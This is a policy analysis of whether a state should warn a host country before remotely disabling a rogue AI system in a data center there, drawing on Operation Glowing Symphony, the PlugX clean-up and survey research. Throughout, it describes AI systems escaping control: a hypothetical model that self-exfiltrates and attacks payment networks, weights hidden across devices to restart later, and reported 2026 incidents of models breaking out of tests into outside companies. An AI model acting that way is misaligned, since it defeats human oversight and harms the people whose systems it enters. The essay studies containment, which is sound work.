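# Whether to Warn a Host State Before Disabling AI Infrastructure on Its Territory

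## What the choice is and when it would arise

A government may one day decide that an AI system running on computers in another country must be stopped. It must then decide whether and when to tell that country. A warning can keep the country from mistaking the shutdown for an attack, and it can bring help from the people who control access to the building. But it can also reach the company that runs the computers, or the AI system itself, in time for someone to move or copy the system. There is no known public case of a state disabling a data center abroad to stop an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cyber operations, police work, shipping law, and military strikes, none of which closely matches the AI case.

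In a hypothetical case, a company in country A develops an AI system that can write software and operate other computers. The system gains access to its own files and starts running on rented servers in a data center in country B, from which it breaks into payment networks. The developer's engineers cannot stop it, because the servers are not theirs. Country C, whose banks are losing money, has found a way into the data center's management software and could switch off the right machines remotely within minutes. The data center company thinks it has an ordinary customer. As far as anyone in C can tell, the government of B has not heard about any of this.

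### The four parties

Country C, the acting state, is the government or coalition that wants the infrastructure disabled. Country B, the host state, is where the data center stands. The operator is the company or body that runs the data center or the AI system in it, here the data center company. The fourth party is the AI system. Disabling means making computing equipment unable to run the system, temporarily or permanently, by remote or physical means.

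The acting state knows its own evidence and plan, but it probably knows much less about the building, such as whether the same machines also serve a hospital. It wants the system stopped, and it would also like to keep secret how it gets into the management software and avoid a quarrel with the host state. The host state can find out what else depends on those machines and can lawfully send police into the building. But it may know nothing about the AI system, and if the machines shut down without explanation, its technicians will find traces of a foreign intrusion. It wants to keep its services running and have a say over what foreign governments do on its territory.

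The operator knows the site best. It wants to keep its customers and stay out of trouble, so it could cooperate at once or move a valuable customer's computing jobs somewhere safer. The AI system has whatever information it can reach, which might include the operator's email.

Whether the AI system would use a warning depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from interactions between systems or from people's dependence on them. Trading programs that set each other off faster than anyone can intervene would be an example of the accidental kind. According to the paper, an accidental incident ends once someone breaks the link between the systems, whereas an adversarial system adapts to the response.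 A leak of the warning to the operator or the AI system, deliberate or not, is therefore most dangerous in the adversarial case, though the operator could still misuse the warning in the accidental case.

### Stopping one copy and removing every copy

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model. A workload is a computing job in progress, such as one running copy of the model with its current task. An operator can sometimes move a workload to other machines. When country C switches off the servers in B, the workload ends. The weights remain on the disks, and any copies elsewhere also survive, so someone can start the model again.

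Gruetzemacher builds his framework around this difference. Containment halts the incident by removing what the system runs on, such as data centers, networks or power. Threat neutralization removes the system itself. It has to happen before the infrastructure is restored, or the danger will return almost in full. He imagines an AI system that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities seem to be relaxing their measures. He grants that a system scattered this way would run very slowly.

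Containment, the first step, takes minutes and works better without warning. Neutralization, the second, requires searching disks and customer records, and in the hypothetical the police who can seize those disks belong to country B. If country C angers B by acting without notice in the first step, it may lose B's help in the second.

The hypothetical also makes the large assumption that one data center matters. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull". Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system has broken free but has not yet spread to backup infrastructure. He also expects an abrupt jump from one data center to many, with few incidents involving only two or three.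 If he is right, the choice of whether to warn a single host would arise mostly in that window. After that, there may be dozens of hosts, and a warning shared with all of them would be unlikely to stay secret.

### Four kinds of notice

The acting state has four broad ways to tell the host, apart from never telling it at all.

| Kind of notice | When the host hears | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
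| Advance notice | Before the action, with enough time to respond | The target, the reason, the time and the method |
| Partial notice | Before the action | Less than that: the acting state withholds the exact target, time or method, or tells only a few people |
| Simultaneous notice | As the action begins | Potentially everything, since little remains to protect except the method |
| After-the-fact notice | Once the action is complete | Whatever the acting state chooses to disclose |

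In the hypothetical, C could give full advance notice by having its foreign minister call B's at noon about a shutdown planned for six. It could give partial advance notice, which leaves out details or reaches fewer people, by telling only the head of B's cyber agency that it will act against some data center in B that week. It could also call as it sends the shutdown command, or the next morning.

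The lead time is the interval between the notice and the action, and the dilemma arises because everyone gets the same amount of it. Suppose the host needs *h* hours to check the claim and do something useful, a leak takes *d* hours to reach the operator or the AI system, and whoever receives it then needs *m* hours to copy the weights or move the workload. A lead time of *L* hours is long enough for the host only if *L* is at least *h*, and safe against a leak only if *L* is less than *d* + *m*. A warning can therefore meet both conditions only if *h* is less than *d* + *m*.

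The acting state will not know these numbers in advance, and they are not independent. The more people the host consults to check the claim, the sooner one of them is likely to talk. The host needs time to check the claim and to help, but a message such as "this is us, and we are stopping only these machines" may prevent a misreading even if it arrives as the machines shut down. That benefit of notice therefore depends less on early warning.

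It is hard to say how long checking would take, but there is a figure for the easiest case, in which a company checks its own system. Axios reports that under a procedure OpenAI adopted this year, staff who receive an alarm about a dangerous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Officials in country B would start with a claim from a foreign government, which might rest on intelligence that C does not want to show them.

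They would also lack an agreed test to apply. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control generally means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it, but published definitions vary a good deal. Gruetzemacher counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, covers any case in which a large AI system pursues, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which would include faults that a company could fix in an afternoon. Officials in B could therefore accept every fact in C's message and still deny that there is an emergency.

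### Three kinds of host

So far country B has had no character, and the answer depends heavily on what kind of government it has.

If B is willing and able to act, C may not need to touch the data center. B orders the operator to cut the power, keeps the disks and starts looking for other copies. The warning then works as a request for help, and the remaining worry is whether B can act before the news leaks.

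B may be willing to act but slow. Its ministers may believe C but need a court order, or have nobody who can identify the machines to switch off. These delays increase *h*, and the news could leak from each office that joins the discussion. Still, B might consent faster than it can act, because a raid takes many people, whereas one minister with the right authority might be enough to give C permission to go ahead.

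The hardest case is a host that is allied with the operator or runs the system itself. Telling B is then the same as telling the operator, and *d* falls to almost nothing. C also gains little from B's checking, since B already knows more about the system than C does. If a ministry in B runs the system and can stop it at will, nobody has lost control of it, and C's real objection is to what B is doing. B would then be right to call the shutdown an attack.

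The acting state may not know which of these governments it faces. The host government could also be divided, for example between a cyber agency that wants the system gone and a finance ministry that owns part of the data center.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

This year AI models broke into outside companies' computers, the part of the hypothetical that would previously have been easiest to dismiss. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These incidents show that agents can get into computers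 without permission, and an agent that can do this over the internet can do it across a border. None of them involved an AI system settling in a foreign data center beyond its developer's reach.

Legislators have responded with proposals for emergency shutdown powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on July 23, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. The article also raised the question of whether the bill would cover an incident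 like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a company that receives an order to preserve the model weights and, as far as practicable, notify every operator and user of the system. The company may well run its model on servers abroad, but the bill contains no duty to tell the country where those servers are located. An American order could therefore switch off machines in a host state, and that state's government might learn of it from the company's customers.

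The power would be of limited use against the system in country B. The order goes to a company, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the scheme relies on companies' cooperation. In the hypothetical, the developer is willing to cooperate but has no control over the servers. A Californian proposal has the same limit. It would let state authorities issue binding shutdown orders that stay in force during court challenges, but Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports an acknowledgement in the underlying state report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. When domestic orders can't stop a system, a government must either persuade the host to act or disable the system across the border itself.

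### What the response plans leave open

The small literature on responding to a runaway AI system mostly does not address this choice. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures against an AI system that has spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI programs to starve or hunt the rogue system. He chose them because they could have global reach and because the United States might carry them out alone at short notice. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers.

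Vermeer's analysis still involves foreign governments. One way to disrupt the internet is to shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate those servers, and three of them have their headquarters in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer also warns that the electromagnetic pulse would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and could draw a nuclear response, unless governments communicated and gave a credible signal of intent. Disabling one data center by remote command is far less dangerous, but the host could also misread it, because it would see the damage before it learned the motive.

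Vermeer also says that where authorities can identify specific targets, options with less collateral damage would probably be better, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers. That is close to the situation in country B. He concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would make more such options available, but he does not work out what to tell those partners once a crisis has begun.

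Gruetzemacher's framework includes single data centers, and its list of responses includes a coordinated international response and shutdowns across several jurisdictions, but he doesn't say how governments would arrange these. He calls the missing discussion of international coordination one of the framework's most significant limitations, because no single nation could manage a major incident spread across borders "without cooperation or violations of other nations' sovereignty". When deciding whether to warn the host, a government would often have to choose between cooperating with it and violating its sovereignty.

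## The 2016 American dispute over warning allies

In 2016, U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, wanted to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers in other countries, some of them American allies. Senior officials disagreed about whether to warn those countries first. The dispute over this plan, called Operation Glowing Symphony, is the closest well-documented case of a government debating whether to warn a host state, although the target was not an AI system. The Washington Post broke the story in May 2017, relying largely on unnamed current and former officials. The National Security Archive, a private research group at George Washington University, later obtained some of Cyber Command's own papers, with long passages redacted.

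### The plan

WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) cites participants who said that Islamic State distributed its material worldwide through just ten core accounts and servers. Cyber Command's team got into the network partly by sending emails that tricked members into giving it access. It then planned to log in as the group's administrators, delete files and change the passwords to lock the owners out.

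The ten core accounts and servers were scattered around the world, outside Syria and Iraq, on machines that also held ordinary customers' files. The team therefore spent months on small missions to show that it could remove the group's files from a server that also held something vital, such as hospital records, without touching the rest. This is much narrower than disabling a data center, because the machines would keep running and only the group's files would disappear.

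### The case for telling the hosts and the case against

Pentagon planners listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host the material, and a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room followed. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, a summary of the Post's report, CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper wanted to tell the host countries. Their agencies rely on foreign governments for arrests, intelligence and counterterrorism work, and they worried that an ally that discovered an unannounced American operation on its territory might be less willing to help afterwards. One former official, whom The Washington Times (2017) quoted from the Post, asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United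 States without notice.

Defense Secretary Ash Carter, Joint Chiefs chairman Joseph Dunford and Cyber Command's head, Michael Rogers, saw no need to warn allies. They argued that the Pentagon already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet and that it expected no harm to anything else on the servers. They also thought word of the operation could leak, which would alert the target and let other adversaries discover Cyber Command's methods.

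The two camps were partly answering different questions. Authority under American law does not settle whether an ally will be angry or whether international law requires notice. The Pentagon's point about protecting its methods also looks weaker than its point that a warning could alert the target. A former defense official said that the job "didn't require exquisite tools", and there is little to hide about logging in with a stolen password. But the target can end that kind of access just by changing the password. An acting state could be in the same position if it had found only one way into a data center's management software.

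Volz (2020) reported in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* that former officials also remembered an argument over whether to destroy the group's accounts or keep collecting intelligence from them. Carter, in *A Lasting Defeat*, his account of the wider campaign, complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block Cyber Command's tools to protect their intelligence collection. It is therefore hard to know how much of the resistance was about the host countries.

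### What the argument cost in time

Cyber Command started Operation Glowing Symphony in November, though the Post reported that it had meant to start at the end of September. The command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* describes part of what happened in between. Other agencies reviewed the plan, and some formally refused to agree to it. Cyber Command could not resolve all their objections, so it took them to the defense secretary. Committees of deputies and then of cabinet members met and adjusted the plan. The command wrote that the time this took had prevented it from doing something "as originally designed", but the words saying what are redacted.

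The censors also removed the objections, so the question of notifying allies may explain only part of the delay. Officials do seem to have settled it among the last matters. Martelle (2018) gives a timeline of the released papers in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, dating the concept of operations to September 12, an agreed notification plan to November 4, and the authorization to November 8. Almost all of the notification plan is blacked out. Martelle could establish only that it lists contacts for Israel and the Netherlands, whose part in the operation is unknown.

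Volz reports that frustration with the process was one motive for the rules President Trump approved in 2018, which require less review by other agencies. The rules made it quicker for the military to get approval, but they are classified, so the public cannot tell whether they require anyone to warn an ally.

### Who heard, and what happened with Germany

The outcome was a compromise. The United States notified about 15 of the listed countries, while about 20 apparently heard nothing. Cyber Command acted in only five or six countries. Even if all of them were among the 15, the United States warned at least nine governments about an operation it then did not carry out on their territory. Each of those warnings risked a leak, though there was no intrusion to explain. No public account gives the reason Cyber Command did not act in those countries. Some hosts may have objected or removed the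 material themselves, or the group may have moved it.

Germany was the most difficult case in the meetings. It was a close ally, but a few years earlier it had quarreled with Washington over the disclosure that American intelligence had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. Cyber Command wiped material from a server there. According to *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019), the United States informed the German government "in some fashion" but did not ask for its consent in advance, which caused much frustration.

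Smeets describes the episode in two sentences and does not say when the Germans heard, how much they learned, or whether they reduced cooperation afterwards. Still, the episode suggests that a warning alone may not win the goodwill that Brennan and Kerry wanted. A government that learns of an operation but has no say in it can either accept the intrusion or quarrel with an ally, and it can no longer truthfully tell its parliament that it did not know.

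Smeets also expects adversaries to exploit this kind of friction. They can choose which countries' networks to use, and it would make sense to choose those of close American allies that do not want American forces operating there. An AI developer that wanted to be hard to shut down could choose its data center locations in the same way.

In a briefing of November 22, two weeks after the authorization, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) also recorded a proposal from its teams to pass some newly found targets to allied partners, who would then act on them. The appeal, according to Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020), is that allies sometimes have fewer legal restrictions or better access. The command recommended making a written agreement with the partners first, because it was unclear who would check that an ally's action did not disrupt another agency's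 work. The partners were not necessarily the host states, but if a host took on such a target, the acting state would not have to intrude.

### Whether it worked

In assessments written 30 and 120 days after the launch, Cyber Command judged that it had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain", The Washington Times (2020) reported (ISIL is another name for Islamic State). More concretely, Cyber Command claimed that it had forced the group to spend time and resources. Intelligence officers, however, concluded about a month into the campaign that the effect was short-lived at best, according to the Post. The group had restored material or moved it to other servers, and according to The New York Times' *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment* (2017), it had stored some in encrypted form online, ready to download elsewhere.

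Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. A former defense official told the Post that the Pentagon tends to count a temporary disruption as success, while intelligence analysts want proof of a lasting one. The two sides may also have been looking at different parts of the group's work, since the videos may have come back quickly while the system for distributing them did not. WNYC's sources said most of the group's media servers were still down after six months, because people in a war zone with few credit cards or bank accounts struggled to order new ones.

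The operation's effects are also difficult to separate from those of the war. Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint pointed out that many of the group's media staff had died in the fighting, so its output would probably have fallen anyway. Martelle cites research that found English-language extremist activity on Twitter had repeatedly fallen and recovered until November 2016, then dropped and did not recover in the following months, but he treats this only as a correlation. Carter, who had pushed for the operation and opposed giving notice, wrote in 2017 that he was "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command's effectiveness against the group.

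### Whether a warning leaked

No public account identifies a government that leaked the warning. American intercepts suggested that some militants did not know what was happening to their accounts, so the notices to about 15 countries do not seem to have alerted all the militants. Carter himself wrote that, to his surprise, nothing leaked from his meetings with allied defense ministers about the campaign, which is some evidence against the leak argument. But those ministers were committed partners in a war and were mostly discussing what each country would contribute. A list of servers would have been more useful to the target, and more people might have seen it.

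One redacted passage, however, is weak evidence that a notice leaked. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* says the command was still working out how far an adversary had "exploited this opportunity", but censors removed the details of both the adversary and the opportunity. Marks, in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, took the adversary to be another state, such as Russia or Iran, watching from inside Islamic State's networks. Vavra (2020), in *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains in its mission*, took it to be Islamic State itself. The surviving words seem to place the episode before the offensive actions began, and the recommendation that follows calls some unnamed matter an unresolved policy issue. A leaked notice would fit these fragments, but so would several other explanations.

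If Marks is right, the exposure had nothing to do with warning allies. As Martelle told NPR in *Newly Released Government Documents Detail U.S. Cyberoffensive On ISIS* (2020), others can watch what an intruder does on networks the intruder doesn't own. An acting state that stays silent to protect its methods could therefore still reveal them by using them.

### How far the case carries over to AI infrastructure

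Islamic State's propaganda videos were easy to repost, and the group had many supporters willing to do it. The New York Times contrasts the videos with Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which stood in one place and which American code damaged badly enough to set the program back by perhaps a year. An AI system falls somewhere between the two, because its weights are a file, like a video, but need suitable hardware to run. Disabling a data center might therefore stop a model for months if the operator has nowhere else to run it, or for hours if the operator has a copy and spare machines abroad.

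A leak would be more dangerous in the AI case, which strengthens Carter's side of the argument. Islamic State already had copies of its material, so a warning would mainly have saved it some inconvenience. An AI operator without a backup could use the warning to make one. The warning could also leak more easily. Few officials in an allied government would want to tip off Islamic State, but some might have friends at a local data center company, or might write an email that the AI system could read.

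The Pentagon's claim that it would harm nothing else is weaker when the target is AI infrastructure. Cyber Command estimated that Glowing Symphony would have no collateral effects, and it had practiced for months to avoid them. Switching off machines would stop whatever else was running on them, and the host would be more likely to mistake that for an attack than if some terrorist videos disappeared.

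The hosts in 2016 were also unusually easy to deal with, since most were friendly and few would have needed persuading that Islamic State was an enemy. Even so, Germany was unhappy. A host would probably be harder to satisfy if it doubted the acting state's account of an AI system or earned taxes from the company that runs it. The case provides no evidence about hosts allied with the operator, because nobody seems to have proposed warning a government that might side with Islamic State.

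Probably the most transferable finding is that the delay came from an argument inside the American government, before the host countries had any chance to be slow. A delay of a month or more was tolerable against a propaganda network, but an AI system might copy itself elsewhere within hours, so a similar delay could use up all the available time before anyone contacted the host. Cyber Command also found that its communication with other agencies was adequate during planning but declined once the operation started. If it struggled to keep its own government informed, it would have found it even harder to keep a worried foreign ministry up to date.

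## The case for warning the host state first

One argument for warning the host state first is that a remote shutdown can be reversed. In the hypothetical, country C can switch off the right machines in country B within minutes, but it cannot stop someone from switching them on again the same evening. Keeping them off requires people inside the building, who answer to B.

### What only the host can do

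B's police can enter the data center, cut the power to the machines and guard the room afterwards. They can also seize the disks, including unplugged backups that no command sent over a network would reach. B's courts can order the operator to hand over passwords and customer records, which may show where else the same customer rents servers. They can also punish the operator if it restarts the system. C has none of these powers in B. These powers matter most after the shutdown, when someone has to find any remaining copies of the weights.

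B can also learn quickly what else runs on the machines. If a hospital keeps patient records there, B can have the hospital switch to its backups before the power goes off, or send an engineer to disconnect only the racks running the AI. C would struggle to be so precise from outside the country.

C may also have the wrong target. Intruders often work through a chain of other people's computers, so the internet address that C's banks recorded may belong to another victim. The operator may have rented the machine to someone new since the attack. A laboratory in B may even be running the AI system as a test that got out of hand, and could stop it after one phone call. B can check the operator's records and call the customer, whereas C might discover the mistake only after shutting down the wrong machines.

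None of this helps C unless B is willing to act on what a foreigner tells it. Some of the best evidence on whether a state will do so comes from the removal of a computer worm.

### The PlugX clean-up

PlugX is a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. The Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop one version of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. That version copied itself onto USB drives and spread around the world, and the infected machines kept contacting a server for instructions. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security firm, took over the server's internet address, which had apparently gone out of use. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the firm paid $7 for it. *Unplugging PlugX*, by Sekoia researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024), reports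 that about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the server over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day.

The program had a command to delete itself and weak encryption, so Sekoia could remove it from any infected computer by sending the same single reply. This gave the firm roughly what country C has in the hypothetical, a way to act immediately on computers in other countries. Sekoia decided not to do so without permission. Citing the legal implications, it sent data to police and cyber response teams in the affected countries and asked them to decide whether to remove the program, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. The firm called this "sovereign disinfection".

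Most countries did not take up Sekoia's offer of remote disinfection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records of infected machines, 22 expressed interest in remote disinfection, and 10 carried it out. Sekoia built a website in a week that let each of the ten choose which of its networks to clean. It sent 59,475 delete commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Neither figure gives the number of machines, because several computers can share an address and one computer can change address. Still, 5,539 is only about 6 percent of the addresses that had been contacting the server on a single day.

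In a December 2024 report quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia called the low total unsurprising because the countries that asked for disinfection were not the most infected and some approved only particular networks. SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs* reports that 15 countries accounted for over 80 percent of infections, led by Nigeria, India, China and Iran. An acting state that waits for consent may therefore get it mainly from countries where less action is needed.

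The United States, also high on the list, was an exception. The FBI tested the French commands and confirmed that they deleted the worm, left the computers' normal functions alone and collected no content. The Justice Department then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. Schneier (2025), in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, reports that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server, so even a willing host with a working tool seems to have reached only a fraction of its infected machines.

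It was also slow. French authorities launched the clean-up on July 18, 2024, about ten months after Sekoia took over the server and nearly three months after the firm publicly described the problem. The last American warrant expired on January 3, 2025. Some of this time was spent on research, not on waiting for governments, and nobody had much reason to hurry because the worm had been around for years. But if an AI system could copy itself elsewhere in hours, even a process a hundred times faster might be too slow.

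The case therefore supports the claim that some governments will let a foreign partner act on computers in their territory if they can check the method and choose the targets. It offers little evidence about the harm a leak could do. Sekoia had already published its findings when the clean-up began, but this did no obvious harm because Sekoia controlled the server anyone would have needed to send the infected machines new commands. The machines' owners were also victims who would have wanted the worm removed, whereas a data center operator might want to keep its AI system, and the system itself might act if it learned of the plan.

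The PlugX worm illustrates why C needs someone on site. Aimé and Meslay found that the simple delete command left infected USB drives untouched. They designed a stronger method that could clean a drive, but only while it was plugged in, and it meant altering files on the owner's drive. Neither method could reach infected computers that were offline. C would also be unable to reach a copy of an AI model's weights on an unplugged disk, although unlike the worm, the copy would do nothing until someone ran it.

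### Whether a warning prevents a misreading

The other main argument for advance notice is that the host might otherwise take the shutdown for an attack. The intrusion could alarm B even before any machine goes off. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how hard it is for a government to tell whether a foreign intruder it finds in its networks is spying or preparing an attack, because both begin in much the same way. Country C's access to the data center's management software would look like either. If B finds the access without having been warned, it has to guess what C wanted, and it may wonder which other data centers C has entered.

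A warning gives B the answer only if it reaches the people who see the evidence. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* recounts that Russian radar officers mistook it for a weapon and that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia. According to a history published by EUCOM, the U.S. military's European command, nobody passed the information to the Russian radar technicians.

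Norway's foreign ministry sent its notice to the embassies in Oslo on December 21, five weeks before the launch. The notice named the type of rocket and gave coordinates for where each of the four stages should fall. But it gave a launch period of nearly four weeks instead of a date. The ministry also said that no reply was necessary, so Norway could not know whether anyone in Moscow had read the notice.

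The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the failure was most likely due to a bureaucratic error. Another possibility is that someone in Russia registered the letter but did not notice that this rocket was much bigger than the hundreds previously launched from the same site. In that case, the warning would have arrived but still failed because it did not say how the launch would look on radar, the one fact that mattered to a radar crew.

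Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack. EUCOM describes a general consensus that he was able to conclude there was no danger. The letter seems to have played no part in settling the matter, because Russian observers soon saw from their own tracking that the rocket was heading away from Russian airspace.

Much of this applies to country B. If C's foreign minister warns B's, the warning may still not reach the engineer who sees the machines fail or the duty officer at B's cyber agency. C could ask for confirmation that the duty officer has the message, and could describe what the shutdown will look like in the data center's logs. A short message on the day of the shutdown might also work better than a long letter five weeks earlier. But Norway had nothing to hide and could tell anyone, whereas C would be asking B to pass the warning to technicians, some of whom may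 know people at the operator.

The consequences of a misreading would normally be smaller as well. The Russians had minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. Officials in B would probably have hours or days to work out why some servers had gone offline, unless C used a missile or acted during a military crisis.

### What experiments have found

No published war game or survey experiment seems to have varied whether the state behind a cyber operation warned the target beforehand. The closest studies vary something a warning would change, such as the reason people hear for an attack or how sure they are about who carried it out.

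Explaining the reasons for an attack may not do much to calm people in B. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked Americans how the United States should respond to invented cyberattacks whose features the researchers varied. Support for harsh retaliation rose with deaths and economic damage, and was higher when the attacker was a state agency or a terrorist group than when it was an individual or civilian hacker. Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, which summarizes the study, adds that the reason given for the attack mattered less than the fact of the attack. If people in B react the same way, C would do more to calm them by sparing the hospital's servers than by explaining its reasons. Warning B could also help C spare those servers, since B knows where they are.

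Certainty about the attacker seems to matter more. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin varied the type of attack, its effects, and how soon and how surely the victims could name the attacker. The last two factors, which they group as covertness, had the largest effect on support for retaliation. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 American respondents, people who were less certain about the attacker were less willing to retaliate. This effect was stronger when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival.

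This counts against giving notice, because a warning removes the doubt that seems to restrain people. If C is friendly with B, it might benefit from staying silent and leaving B unsure who was responsible. But B might then blame a neighbor it already distrusts, and C would have caused a quarrel between two other countries. A warning prevents that mistake, even if it makes B angrier with C.

War games suggest that the danger of escalation may be modest in any case. In six games described by the Council on Foreign Relations, teams suffered large cyberattacks and learned who was responsible, but none chose to respond to the attacks. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a later game with 580 players to study how new technology affects nuclear stability, but did not test advance notice. The record outside games also suggests that the danger may be modest. The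 Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) finds that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way out of a crisis rather than make it worse. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that scholars had not found evidence of states escalating through the new routes that theorists worry about.

This evidence is indirect. The survey respondents were mostly ordinary Americans with nothing at stake, and the players in the war games were not ministers of a country that had just lost a data center. Still, it suggests that the risk of a dangerous misreading is a weaker reason for *advance* notice than people might assume, at least for a remote shutdown. If C plans to bomb the building instead, it has much more to gain from making sure that B understands why. The introduction to *Responding to Uncertainty* cites earlier survey work in which people were more willing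 to retaliate against physical attacks than against cyberattacks with the same effects.

Asking B for consent might also increase public support within C. In *A Matter of Principle*, a survey experiment on military intervention, American respondents were significantly more supportive when the local population consented, even if the mission was cheap and likely to succeed. The effect could be smaller here, because a government's consent to shutting down some servers is less dramatic.

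### Hosts that doubt, delay or take the operator's side

B has good reasons to doubt a warning from C, which might want to spy on the data center or damage an AI company that competes with its own. Better evidence would answer some of these doubts, but perhaps not all. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital and found that they interpreted the attack in line with what they already believed. The respondents were members of the public, but a cabinet that has distrusted C for years may well do the same with C's evidence.

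Delay is harder to deal with because C cannot tell an honest delay from a deliberate one. A minister who asks for another day may be waiting for a judge, or may be giving the operator time. C could make it easier for B to answer quickly by first asking for something small and reversible. For example, B could order the telecom companies that serve the data center to block traffic from the suspect machines for six hours while officials check the claim. This would cut off the easiest route for copying the weights out, without B having to go through the operator. The operator and the AI system would notice that the connection had failed, but they could do less about it. If C turned out to be wrong, the customer would have lost six hours of connectivity.

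C could also set a deadline and announce that it will act alone after that. This would make stalling less useful, but it would also turn the request into a threat and tell an unfriendly host exactly how long it has.

B may also ask for proof that C does not want to give, because it would reveal an informant or a tapped cable. C can partly avoid this problem by telling B where to look instead of how it knows. It might give the times at which certain machines connected to certain banks, and let B check them against its telecom companies' records. Sekoia did something similar when it gave each country records of the infected machines on that country's networks, although Sekoia had no secret source to protect. This approach fails if the detail itself reveals the source. If C names the exact rack, for example, B's technicians may guess that C has been inside the management software.

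Improving the message cannot answer the objection that the host might side with the operator. Such a government would understand the warning and pass it on to the operator, and C would gain little except a record of having tried.

Asking also carries a risk with every kind of host, because B may refuse. If C then acts anyway, it can't plead urgency or confusion, and B would probably resent being overridden more than being surprised. C therefore needs to decide before asking whether it would accept a refusal. If it would not, it should probably inform B instead of asking, and expect some of the frustration that Germany felt in 2016.

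### What a credible warning would contain

A good warning gives B facts it can check without trusting C. The table below is only a sketch of what a full warning might include in the hypothetical, because no government has published a standard form for such a message.

| What C tells B | What B could check for itself |
|---|---|
| Who is sending the message, and an official who can answer questions | Call back on a number that B already has |
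| Which machines C means, by address and by data center | Compare with the telecom companies' records, then with the operator's |
| What the machines did, with times and destinations | Look for the same connections in B's own traffic records |
| Why C thinks that an AI system is responsible and nobody can stop it | Speak to the developer's engineers and try to reach the customer who rents the servers |
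| A digital fingerprint of the weights | Compute the fingerprint of the files on a seized disk |
| When C will act, by what method, and what it will leave alone | Watch whether only the named machines go off |
| What C wants B to do, and by when | Nothing to check, but B can ask for less or offer more |

The first check takes minutes and guards against forged warnings, which would be an easy way to trick a government into shutting down a competitor's data center. The traffic records might take hours. They could show that the machines attacked the banks, but not whether a person or an AI system was giving the orders.

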